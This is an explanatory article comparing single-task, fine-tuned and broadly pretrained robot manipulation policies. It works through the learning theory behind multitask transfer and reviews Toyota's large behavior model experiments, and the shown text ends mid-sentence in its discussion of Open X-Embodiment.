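# Specialised and Generalist Robot Models: Which Performs Better on Narrow Tasks, and What Follows for Deployment

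## What counts as a specialised or a generalist robot model

A robot that learns from data runs on a *policy*, a model that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction it is given, into movements. The inputs are usually camera images and joint positions. The outputs are numbers, such as where the gripper should go next and whether it should close. Developers used to train a separate policy for each job. Over the past few years, many have instead trained one policy on hundreds of tasks, sometimes across several kinds of robot. In 2026, researchers also began to get good results by controlling robots with general AI models that were not built mainly for robots.

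Someone who wants a robot to pack the same boxes all day can therefore choose between different kinds of model. Common sense suggests that the one trained on box-packing should perform better. Testing this is difficult because researchers use "specialist" and "generalist" in conflicting ways.

### How a policy learns

Researchers write a policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of taking action *a* given the observation *o* and the instruction *l*. Most policies plan a short sequence of actions at once. In the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), for example, the policy predicts 16 steps, and the robot carries out eight before the policy plans again from new images.

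In *imitation learning*, a person steers the robot through the job many times, and each recording (a *demonstration*) pairs what the sensors registered with the movement the person chose. The most common form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log π(a | o, l) over the demonstrations. A policy can copy its demonstrations very closely and still fail at the job, because they cover only the situations the person got into. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers.

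*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward based on the outcome, and training increases the policy's expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method doesn't require demonstrations of the right movement, but people do have to define success, reset the scene after each attempt and accept wear on the equipment. Reinforcement learning can produce generalists as well as specialists. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) starts from a broad policy and trains it on many tasks together to keep it broad.

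*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, on broad data. *Fine-tuning*, which some papers call post-training, continues training the pretrained model on a narrower set. Either stage can use imitation or reinforcement learning. The Toyota team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 tasks of its own, and then fine-tuned separate copies on one task each.

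### Four ways to run a robot on one job

| Approach | Robot data behind it | Training on the job itself |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | That one task | All of its robot training |
| Robot foundation model, used as it is | Many tasks, often many robots | No extra stage |
| Fine-tuned specialist | Many tasks, then the one | A second stage on that task |
| General AI model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 | Not built chiefly from robot data | None |

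Researchers usually describe a single-task policy as "trained from scratch", even though it may include pretrained parts. Toyota's single-task policies, for example, start from CLIP, an image encoder already trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, but they have not been trained on any other robot task.

Many robot foundation models are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Developers make them by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to Google's RT-2 of 2023, which learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn a camera image and a text prompt into the position and rotation of a gripper. Developers hope the robot can use what the model learned from the web, such as what a lemon looks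 like.

Training methods have since become more elaborate. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The team had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, including other robots and the web. When controlling a robot, π0.5 first generates a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for it.

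A *world-action model* (WAM) predicts what the cameras will show next as well as which movements to make, whereas a VLA outputs only actions (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, *From World Models to World Action Models*, 2026). Because the predicted images and actions come in matched pairs, a WAM can potentially learn from its own predicted attempts, which is the idea behind *EVO-WAM* (2026). The boundary between WAMs and VLAs is blurry. Some WAMs generate a whole video before the arm moves, while others use prediction only in training and run much like a VLA in operation.

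Robotics researchers first used general AI models as planners. In Google's SayCan system of 2022, a language model broke a job into steps and other software moved the robot. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a study from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) distinguish this arrangement from two others. In one, the model writes a complete control program before the robot starts. In the other, which they call an *agentic manipulation policy*, the model remains involved throughout the task. It examines camera images, writes code that sets timed positions for the gripper, checks the result after the arm moves, and decides what to do next. This third arrangement competes most directly with a trained policy because the general AI model itself chooses the movements.

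### Why the labels mislead

π0.5 is the clearest case. Black and colleagues place it among "generalist robot manipulation policies", although they also say that its second training stage "specializes" it for mobile robots with arms. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks, treat it as a generalist too, and report that it succeeded in 28.0% of attempts. Bagherieh and colleagues cite the same 28.0% on the same benchmark and call π0.5 a specialist, because their generalists are models like Claude Opus 5.5. So a single score for a single model counts as evidence about generalists in one paper and about specialists in another.

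The version of π0.5 tested on RoboLab was fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of real-world demonstrations from one type of robot arm, but not on RoboLab's 120 tasks. That makes it a robot foundation model used as is, adapted to its robot but not to the tasks. Apple's comparison on RoboLab therefore measures general AI models against broad robot policies, not against policies trained for the specific task.

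The Toyota researchers' terminology can mislead in the opposite direction. They use "finetuned specialists" for broad models trained further on one task, and compare them mainly with single-task policies. Both kinds of model are specialised, and the main difference is the finetuned specialists' broad pretraining, so a reader could mistake their better results for evidence that specialisation helps.

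Other papers stretch the words further:

- In *FIERCE* (2026), a specialist is a small, fast, separate policy that starts from a generalist's recorded behaviour and then runs without it. The purpose is to save computation.
- In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), the generalist is one policy for 12 different humanoid bodies and a specialist serves one body. The generalist reached roughly 85% of the specialists' reward, and passed them by about 10% after fine-tuning on each body.
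- In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a model trained on 12 tasks beat a model trained on all 100 when both attempted those 12. A bank of such subset policies then succeeded in 40.6% of attempts across the 100 tasks, against 27.2% for the shared model, though some of that gain came from picking the best checkpoints and settings.

A "specialist" that can perform a dozen tasks is very different from a single-task policy. The term means very little unless the reader knows what the model was trained on and what it was compared with.

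### What makes a task narrow

A *narrow task* has a fixed goal, a fixed robot and a limited range of objects and conditions. This definition depends mainly on where those limits are set, and *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to set them. It defines a task by the range of scenes it can start from, the instruction, and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. It then classifies variations on a base task by what changes. If the base task is "put carrot on plate", a new tablecloth changes only the camera images, while the instruction "put the orange object on the plate" changes only the words. A heavier carrot may look the same but need a different grip, and a different robot arm changes both the images and the movements.

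A narrow task is a base task plus a stated list of departures from it that the policy has to handle. Packing one brand of can into one bin under factory lights is an example. Packing whatever groceries arrive has an equally fixed goal, but it isn't a narrow task because the range of objects is almost unlimited.

A narrow task can also be long and difficult. For example, a single Toyota test task has the robot core an apple, fetch a knife and unsheathe it, halve and slice the apple, wipe the blade and put the knife away.

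### How to tell which did better

*Success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the goal, is the usual measure. It counts a near miss the same as an attempt in which the robot never moved, so some researchers also give partial credit for the steps a robot completes. On RoboLab's most complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 13.5% of the time but had an average score of 0.44 out of 1, which suggests that it often completed part of the task before failing.

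*Throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, measures speed as well as reliability. Suppose one policy succeeds in 95% of attempts and takes five minutes per attempt, while another succeeds in 60% and takes one minute. The slow policy completes about 11 jobs an hour. The fast one completes 36 but leaves 24 failures to clear up. Which is preferable depends on how serious a failure is. Apple's trials on physical arms showed the same conflict between speed and reliability. The general AI model succeeded far more often than two robot foundation models but averaged 280 seconds per success, compared with 62 and 44 seconds for the other two.

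Policies also differ in their robustness to *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a policy trained in and those it meets in use. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that, in simulation, fine-tuning raised success on the target task but reduced performance on others. The fine-tuned policies also did much worse when the researchers varied the target task slightly. This sensitivity may never be noticed in a factory with constant lighting and identical parts, but it would probably show on the first day in a home kitchen.

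The last measure is the amount of data needed to reach a given level of performance, which matters because demonstrations take people's time. Toyota's fine-tuned specialists matched single-task policies with between a fifth and a third of the task data. That figure excludes the 1,700 hours of pretraining data, which is fair for a buyer who gets the broad model ready-made but understates the data needed by an organisation that has to collect everything itself.

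A policy can lead on one of these measures and trail on another, so a claim that it "performs better" needs to name the measure. Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. The Toyota team deliberately chose tasks that policies would complete about half the time, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Small samples add noise. Yang and colleagues calculate that with ten attempts at a task, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way.

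### Models and bodies

The generality of a robot's body is separate from that of its model, although people who hear "general-purpose robot" tend to picture a humanoid. In RoboLab, for example, a tester defines the task first and chooses the robot and the policy afterwards. Bagherieh and colleagues ran the same control software on single-arm, two-arm and mobile robots, changing only the robot description and the camera set-up. A general AI model can therefore drive an arm bolted to a bench that does one thing all day. A humanoid can also run a policy that does only one task, such as sorting cans. Gao, Gautam and colleagues included a can-sorting humanoid among their examples of DexMimicGen, a method that multiplies a few human demonstrations in simulation.

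A fair comparison of models has to use the same robot body for each, since a better hand can easily be mistaken for a better model. The body also limits what any model can do. The gripper in Apple's simulated tests opens to 85 millimetres, so it cannot close around an 11-centimetre pomegranate whichever model controls it. In one episode, the general AI model worked around this by pressing the fruit against the side of a crate and rolling it up the wall.

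## Why specialising should help, and why breadth can help more

The common-sense case for the box-packing model has a short proof behind it. Take a neural network of fixed size and design, and let Π be the set of all policies it could become, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers (its *parameters*). Write R(π) for the error of policy π on task T, averaged over every situation the task can produce. Let π* be the policy in Π with the lowest error on T, and let π′ be the policy in Π with the lowest average error over a hundred tasks, T among them. Both come from the same set, and nothing in that set has a lower error on T than π*, so

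R(π*) ≤ R(π′)

The broad policy can never outperform the best specialist on a task. It can match that specialist, because a large enough network could behave like the best specialist for whichever task the instruction names.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialising on wider grounds. It cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. It adds that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it must learn an unlimited number of them. The theorem is weaker support for specialising than it seems, because it covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Robot tasks all take place in the same physical world, so a model that has learned how objects slide and fall can use that knowledge in most of them.

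Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They also want to judge systems by how fast they learn a new task, and they favour methods that acquire generic knowledge first. Such methods are closer to fine-tuning a specialist than to training a policy from scratch.

### What the proof assumes

π* is the best policy that exists in Π. A robotics team gets the policy that its training finds, and the two can be far apart.

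One reason is a shortage of data. The team can't measure *R* directly, only the error on its demonstrations, and many different policies may fit fifty demonstrations perfectly while behaving differently in other situations. For models that give yes-or-no answers, Baxter (2000) explains in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* that the true error exceeds the error on *m* examples by at most roughly √(d/m), leaving out constants and logarithms. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the set of models is. A very flexible network therefore needs many examples before low error on them is good evidence of low true error.

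The proof also assumes that training succeeds. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the parameters in small steps that each reduce the error, and it can stop at a poor policy even when Π contains a much better one.

The inequality also assumes that the two models are the same size, but in robotics comparisons they often aren't. Many robot foundation models have billions of parameters, while single-task policies tend to be far smaller. A larger network can represent more policies, so its best all-round policy may perform better on T than the smaller network's best policy for T.

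Finally, R averages over one fixed range of situations. If someone moves the lamp or orders boxes from a new supplier, the proof no longer guarantees anything about π*.

### How other tasks can get in the way

*Negative transfer* means that training on other tasks lowers performance on the one that matters. One cause is limited capacity, because tasks that need different internal features compete for the same parameters. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), an early study of networks that learn several tasks at once, found that performance often dropped when the shared layer was much smaller than the combined size of the layers the tasks would need separately. The shared layer usually had to be larger when there were more tasks. This kind of harm should fade in larger models. Gao and colleagues' review of physical AI cites a study in which robot models of about a billion parameters stopped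 improving with more data, while models of seven billion or more kept improving.

Conflicting training signals can reduce performance even when a network has spare capacity. For each task, training computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers (one per parameter) that gives the direction in which the task's error rises fastest. Training then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With several tasks, it typically uses the average of their gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. In that case, a small step against one task's gradient increases the other task's error.

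Conflict between tasks' gradients does little damage alone, because the average gradient still points towards a lower average error. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict becomes harmful when two tasks' gradients also differ greatly in size and the error surface curves so sharply that its slope changes a lot within a single step.

An invented example with two parameters shows why the size of the gradients matters. The gradient is (10, 0) for opening a drawer and (−1, 1) for pressing a button. Their dot product is −10, so they conflict, and their average is (4.5, 0.5). A small step of size *t* against that average changes each task's error by about −*t* times the dot product of the task's own gradient with the average. The drawer's error therefore falls by about 45*t*, while the button's rises by about 4*t*. If the curvature is sharp, the drawer's error falls less than this estimate and the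 button's rises more.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, g₁ becomes (5, 5) and g₂ becomes (0, 1). Their average is (2.5, 3), and the same small step now reduces both errors, by about 25*t* and 0.5*t*. In simulated robot tests, ordinary training of one shared policy left at least half the skills unlearned, while PCGrad matched separately trained policies with millions fewer samples. One policy evidently could learn the tasks together, but ordinary training had failed to find it. However, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

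Two tasks that conflict during training may not conflict at the end. When their average error reaches its minimum, their gradients must cancel out. If both gradients are zero, no trade-off remains between the tasks. If they are equal and opposite, no small change can help one task without harming the other, and the network is left worse at each task than it could be if trained on that task alone.

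Gradient conflict is common in robot models, but the harm it does varies. In one policy's action module, *MorphAct* (2026) found conflict in 48% of comparisons between tasks. Batches of data from the same task also conflicted 43% of the time, so much of the conflict between tasks was probably sampling noise, and one training step on a task raised another task's error by at most 0.8%. By contrast, *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that robots whose gradients agreed less with those of other robots gained less from joint training, or lost more (the correlation was 0.815). Conflict also grew with the variety of robots and the share of poor-quality data.

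### What one task can gain from others

Nearly every manipulation task requires the policy to find an object, judge its distance and bring the gripper to it. A model trained on many tasks has many more examples from which to learn these shared skills.

Caruana describes several ways in which this helps. Suppose two tasks both depend on the distance between the gripper and an object, and each task's training data contain independent errors. A network that learns both can average out the errors, much as if it had more data. This makes it easier for the network to learn which inputs matter for judging distance and which are irrelevant, such as the colour of the table. Some features are also hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from another. A network trained only to plug in a cable might never learn to estimate the exact tilt of the gripper, but one that also learns to pour water could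 learn this from pouring and reuse it for the cable.

Caruana tested whether the advantage of training on extra tasks came from their relation to the main task by shuffling the extra tasks' training signals among the examples. This kept the extra tasks but destroyed their connection with the main one, and the advantage disappeared.

Baxter puts a formula on the saving. Suppose *N* related tasks share a set of features that takes *W* parameters to compute, and each task needs only about *k* parameters of its own to combine those features. For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to

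k + W/N

For instance, if *W* is 10,000 and *k* is 100, a task learned alone requires 10,100 in these units. The requirement per task falls to 1,100 with 10 tasks and to 200 with 100 tasks. Once the model has learned the features, a new task from the same family needs only about *k*, which is the hope behind fine-tuning.

If there are no shared features to learn, *W* is zero and extra tasks bring no saving. The result also assumes that the tasks come from one "environment" in which a single set of features works well. Caruana had already criticised earlier versions of this theory for lacking a good definition of related tasks, and for bounds too loose to rule out cases in which adding tasks made performance worse.

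Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove a similar result for imitation learning. They simplify the problem by assuming that the robot's motion and the expert's control rule are both linear. A policy that learns from scratch then has an error of roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of data points. If the policy starts from a representation learned on other tasks, its error is at most about

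(r × s) / (data points from other tasks) + (r × u) / (data points from the target task)

where *s* is the number of variables describing the state of the robot and its surroundings, *u* is the number of control inputs, and *r* is the size of the shared representation. With 50 state variables, 10 inputs and a representation of size 5, the policy trained from scratch has to learn 500 parameters from the target task's data. The pretrained one has to learn only 50, because the rest come from the other tasks.

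The first term shrinks towards zero as data from the other tasks accumulate, so in this idealised setting pretraining keeps its advantage however much target data there is. This requires that the shared representation can express the target task exactly and that the other tasks take the robot through the states the target task involves. *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (2020) reaches a comparable result for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. With a good shared representation, the number of demonstrations needed for a new task depends on the number of actions and no longer on the representation's complexity.

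### When conditions change

Broad training may also expose a policy to a wider range of lighting, objects and camera angles. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that shows why this matters. They consider a model *h* that learns in *source* conditions and then works in *target* conditions. Writing εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) for its error in each, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

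εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

- εₛ(h) is the model's error in the conditions it trained in.
- d̂, which they call the HΔH-divergence, measures how different the two sets of conditions are for this type of model. Take any two models of the type and compare how often they disagree on source samples with how often they disagree on target samples. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces.
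- The square root corrects for estimating the divergence from a limited sample, with *m′* examples from each set of conditions. It shrinks as the sample grows. As before, *d* is the flexibility of the set of models.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no one model does well in both places, and good performance in training is a poor guide to performance at work.

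The divergence depends on how much policies that agree in training disagree under new conditions. Suppose every can in the demonstrations is red. A policy that looks for red things and a policy that looks for cylinders will agree throughout training, so the demonstrations can't show which is right. The two disagree when a blue can arrives. The more pairs of policies disagree in this way, and the more often they do, the less reliably training error predicts error under the new conditions.

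To prove the bound, let *h\** be the model that achieves λ. In target conditions, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their rate of disagreement is at most half the divergence higher in target conditions than in source conditions. In source conditions, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound, apart from the correction for sampling.

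Breadth can lower the bound on target error by bringing training conditions closer to deployment conditions, even if it raises the source error. In a made-up example, a single-task policy has a source error of 0.02, a divergence term of 0.20 and a λ of 0.02, while a broad model has 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03. Without the sampling term, the bound is 0.24 for the single-task policy and 0.14 for the broad model. If conditions were the same in deployment as in training, only the source error would matter, and the single-task policy would do better.

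The theorem is only a guide for robots, because it covers yes-or-no decisions on independent examples, and a robot's own mistakes can lead it into situations unlike its training data even when the room has not changed. Variety alone also does not tighten the bound. Data from a thousand tasks recorded on clean laboratory tables may be no more like the conditions in a greasy workshop than data from one task.

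Data on a single task can also provide wide coverage. Gao and colleagues cite single-task experiments in which performance in new settings improved as the training data included more places and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same places eventually stopped helping. A team that cares about one task could therefore get some of the benefit of breadth by recording that task in many conditions.

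### Where specialising overtakes breadth

Ben-David and colleagues also work out when to stop using source data. They consider training that minimises α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error), and find the α that gives the lowest bound. Let *A* be the total difference between source and target, combining the divergence, sampling and λ terms. Once there are more than about *d*/*A*² target examples, the best α is 1. It is then better to ignore the source data, even if the supply is infinite, because they introduce an error that more source data cannot remove. In their illustration, *d* is 1,601 and *A* is 0.715, so the threshold is about 3,130 target examples.

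Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single-task robot policy has an error of 100/n after *n* demonstrations of task T. A broad model trains on the same *n* demonstrations mixed with data from other tasks, and has an error of 0.05 + 30/n. The 30 is smaller than 100 because the broad model has less left to learn from T, as in the second term of Zhang and colleagues' bound. The 0.05 remains however large *n* becomes, because the broad model must also serve the other tasks.

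The two errors are equal when 70/n = 0.05, which gives n = 1,400. The broad model has the lower error with fewer than 1,400 demonstrations, and the single-task policy does above that number.

| Demonstrations of T | Single-task policy | Broad model (floor 0.05) | Fine-tuned specialist (floor 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 700 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.053 |
| 1,400 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
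| 2,800 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 7,000 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.014 |
| 14,000 | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.012 |

Fine-tuning on T should lower the floor, because the model no longer has to perform the other tasks. The crossing point is 70 divided by the floor, so lowering the floor to 0.01 moves it from 1,400 demonstrations to 7,000. If fine-tuning removes the floor, the fine-tuned model's error is 30/n, and the single-task policy never matches it.

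This is consistent with the proof at the start of the section, because a fine-tuned specialist is also a policy chosen for T. Pretraining only changes where in Π the search begins. In 1997, Caruana similarly advised training on many tasks together but, when there is a trade-off, usually favouring the main task and letting the others get worse.

How far fine-tuning lowers the floor depends partly on how much of the model it can change. If the pretrained features stay frozen and only a small final layer learns, any mismatch between the features and the task remains. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) used that arrangement in control experiments, and the single-task controller eventually overtook the others. The crossing can come much earlier than in the table. On a low-cost robot arm in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a fine-tuned π0.5 was far ahead with 12 or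 25 demonstrations, but a policy with no pretraining was at least as successful from 100 onward.

### What experiments should find

Theory can't tell a team which model will win on its task, because the floor and the other constants are rarely known in advance. It does predict how the results should change as researchers vary the data, the conditions and the models:

- With few demonstrations of the task, models with broad pretraining should win, and their lead should shrink as demonstrations accumulate. The amount of pretraining should matter less too, a trade-off that *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* reports in simulation. An experiment at a single data size could favour either side.
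- When test conditions differ from those in the task's demonstrations, breadth should help more than it does in unchanged conditions, as long as the broad data include something like the new ones. More varied demonstrations of the single task should close part of the gap.
- With plentiful data and fixed conditions, a single-task policy should match or beat a broad model of the same size used as it is. If the broad model wins even there, the likeliest explanation is that single-task training failed to find a good policy.
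- The advantage of specialising should be greatest in small models, where tasks compete most for capacity, and should shrink as models grow.
- A fine-tuned specialist should beat the broad model it came from on the chosen task. It should lose to a single-task policy only when task data are plentiful, if at all.
- Unrelated tasks and poor demonstrations should help less than related, well-performed ones, and may do harm. Easy tasks should gain least from breadth, since they leave the least room for improvement. Caruana saw a hint of this when a robot learned to predict its own sensor readings at several distances, and joint training helped the long-range predictions most.

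## Experiments comparing training from scratch with starting from a broad model

The best way to test these predictions is to train one network design twice, once on the task alone and once after broad pretraining, with everything else the same. The Toyota Research Institute came closest to this in July 2025, in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Its single-task policies and its broad model share one design, a diffusion model, which refines random numbers in steps into a planned movement. They are also the same size, so the proof that no broad policy can beat the best specialist applies to them. The single-task policies also had ample training, with 100,000 steps each on a real task, compared with 30,000 for a fine-tuned specialist.

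### How the Toyota team ran its trials

All the robots were pairs of table-mounted arms, real or simulated. Toyota's staff recorded about 545 of the 1,700 hours of pretraining data, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public collections.

The team compared a single-task policy, the broad model without fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned specialist on 19 familiar tasks (16 simulated, 3 real), which had demonstrations in the pretraining data. On 13 new tasks (8 simulated, 5 real), it compared only the single-task policy and the fine-tuned specialist.

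Each policy attempted each task 50 times on real robots or about 200 times in simulation, under each set of conditions. That came to 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the operators didn't know which policy was running, and the policies alternated in random order. Before each attempt, the operator matched the objects to a saved image laid over the live camera view, so that they started in nearly the same positions for every policy.

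Robotics studies rarely run this many attempts. The Toyota team considers them necessary because, with only 50, the confidence interval around a success rate is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

To compare success rates, the team used a sequential test, which works through the paired attempts one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. (The preprint cites a test by Lai, while the data the team released in April 2026 list Barnard's exact test.) The team compared average partial-credit scores with Welch's t-test. It tightened the thresholds so that the chance of finding any false difference between policies was about 5% for each task. Across 16 tasks, chance alone could therefore produce false differences on up to 0.8 tasks on average.

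The team also tested the policies under distribution shift. In simulation, it changed the lighting, camera positions and surface textures, and sometimes added clutter. On real robots, it either used unfamiliar objects or moved the task to a station where nobody had recorded demonstrations of it.

### Fine-tuned specialists against single-task policies

Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned specialists did significantly better than the single-task policies in every setting, real and simulated, with and without distribution shift. The results for individual tasks are less uniform:

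| Tasks | Conditions | Comparisons | Fine-tuned specialist significantly better | Single-task policy significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, simulated | Normal | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Familiar, simulated | Shifted | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Familiar, real | Normal | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Familiar, real | Shifted | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| New and complex, real | Normal | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| New and complex, simulated | Normal | 5 | 3 | 0 |
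| New and complex, simulated | Shifted | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The increase from three tasks to ten is the clearest support for the prediction that broad training helps most when conditions change. Both kinds of policy performed worse on most tasks under distribution shift, but the single-task policies declined more.

In normal conditions, 12 of the 16 familiar simulated tasks showed no significant difference between the policies. The policies may still have differed, because 200 attempts are often too few to detect a gap of ten percentage points. Even so, someone with one fixed job and steady conditions might gain little from pretraining if they already have a few hundred demonstrations.

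On the complex new tasks, such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, success rates were often too low to separate the policies, so partial credit was a better measure. The fine-tuned specialists completed significantly more of the job on four of the five real tasks, and on four of the five simulated ones in both conditions. One real task was to set a breakfast tray, which involved opening a cabinet, placing cups and fruit, and pouring cereal. The single-task policy never finished it in 50 attempts, but the fine-tuned specialist sometimes did.

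Single-task policies beat the fine-tuned specialist on one simulated task in each condition. In normal conditions, the single-task policy turned a cup upside down in 68.5% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the specialist. The specialist never left its starting position in 89 of its 200 attempts. The team traced this to demonstrations in which the arm stayed still for a moment before the operator began. Motionless openings made up 11.7% of the simulated pretraining data but only 3.3% of the data from Toyota's real robots, and the real robots didn't freeze. This loss therefore has more to do with flawed data than with the breadth of the pretraining. Under distribution shift, the single-task policy did better at stacking plates. The team found no systematic cause, and one such result in 16 could be chance.

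### How much task data pretraining replaced

Toyota's team trained policies on 15%, 50% and 100% of the 392 demonstrations for each of five complex simulated tasks. The team found by interpolation that a fine-tuned specialist needed less than 30% of the demonstrations (fewer than 118) to match a single-task policy trained on all of them. On the real breakfast task, a specialist fine-tuned on 15% of the data, or about 34 demonstrations, got further through it than a single-task policy trained on all 229.

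The team also varied the pretraining data, using a quarter of Toyota's own tasks, half of them, all of them, or all of them plus the public data. With 15% of the task data, each increase in pretraining data brought a significant improvement. Adding the public data brought a significant benefit with up to 50% of the task data, but the team doesn't report a significant benefit with 100%. It concludes that developers with plenty of task data may need less pretraining, which is the trade-off the theory predicts.

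Two familiar tasks suggest the same for the choice between pretraining and none:

| Task | Demonstrations | Single-task policy | Broad model as it was | Fine-tuned specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put kiwi in centre of table, real | 49 | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn mug right side up, real | 490 | 84% | 56% | 88% |
| Put kiwi in centre of table, simulated | 49 | 13.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Turn mug right side up, simulated | 490 | 37.5% | 48.5% | 46.5% |

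On the real robots, the fine-tuned specialist led by 38 points on the task with 49 demonstrations and by four points on the task with 490. In theory, the lead should shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, although these tasks also differ in ways other than the amount of data. The simulated kiwi task does not fit the pattern, because the fine-tuned specialist often froze there too.

How the team ended attempts also affected these figures. The simulator stopped every attempt after a fixed time, while human operators let real robots continue as long as they were making progress. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real kiwi attempts, the single-task policy fell from 44% to 20% and the fine-tuned specialist from 82% to 70%. On the mug task, both fell to around 50%. The time-limited figures are more relevant to a factory with a fixed cycle time.

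These results don't show what happens when task data are plentiful. The largest number of demonstrations for any evaluation task was 533, for the bicycle rotor. If single-task policies overtake fine-tuned specialists only after thousands of demonstrations, as in the invented crossing-point example, the Toyota trials used too few demonstrations to show it.

### The broad model without fine-tuning

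Pretraining alone did not make the broad model better overall than the single-task policies. The team made eight comparisons on the three familiar real tasks, one for each task and set of conditions. The broad model was significantly worse in three and indistinguishable from the single-task policy in five. In simulation, it did better on three tasks and worse on four in normal conditions, and better on four and worse on two under distribution shift. Its average over the simulated tasks was not significantly different from that of the single-task policies in either condition.

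The results in normal conditions fit the prediction for models of the same size, even though there was only a moderate amount of task data. More surprisingly, in the real trials under distribution shift, the broad model on average still did worse than the single-task policies at unfamiliar stations and only matched them on unfamiliar objects. Broad training seems to have made the model robust only after fine-tuning had directed it to the right task.

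Much of the broad model's difficulty was in following instructions. Several simulated tasks start from identical-looking scenes, so only the instruction shows which object to move, and the broad model often moved the wrong one. A single-task policy can't make this mistake because it has learned only one task. Removing the motionless openings from the pretraining data made the robots start promptly, but the broad model then performed the wrong task more often. The team suspects that those openings had made the network rely on the instruction, since the images alone didn't distinguish the tasks.

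The Toyota team attributes part of this weakness to its model's small language component, and says that larger VLAs look better in early tests. The model's results without fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to how newer broad models perform.

The results may also slightly underrate Toyota's own broad model, because the team found a bug in the pretraining code after the trials. The code sometimes scaled the numbers in one data source by the range of another instead of its own. Repeating the real trials would have been expensive, so the team pretrained a corrected model and tested it only on the 16 familiar simulated tasks. The correction made little difference in normal conditions, but under distribution shift the corrected model beat the original on four tasks and on average. The published results therefore probably understate how well the broad model copes with change. The team did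 not check whether specialists fine-tuned from the corrected model would also improve.

The statistical tests also compare only particular trained networks. They show that one network beat another, but not how often the same method would win if the team trained both again from different random starting points. Running more attempts with the same networks would not fix this weakness.

### The earlier record

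Earlier comparisons are harder to interpret, because the models differed in size and design as well as in training data.

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled 60 datasets from 34 robotics laboratories, a collection that later supplied part of Toyota's pretraining data. They trained two models on data from nine kinds of robot arm: RT-1-X, with 35 million parameters, and RT-2-X, a VLA with 55 billion. They compared these with models that had each trained on one laboratory's dataset. Such a dataset could include many tasks, so the comparison models were not single-task policies, and the experiment tested whether data from other robots and laboratories help.

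Where data were scarce, they did. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own model on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. Where data were plentiful, the results were different:

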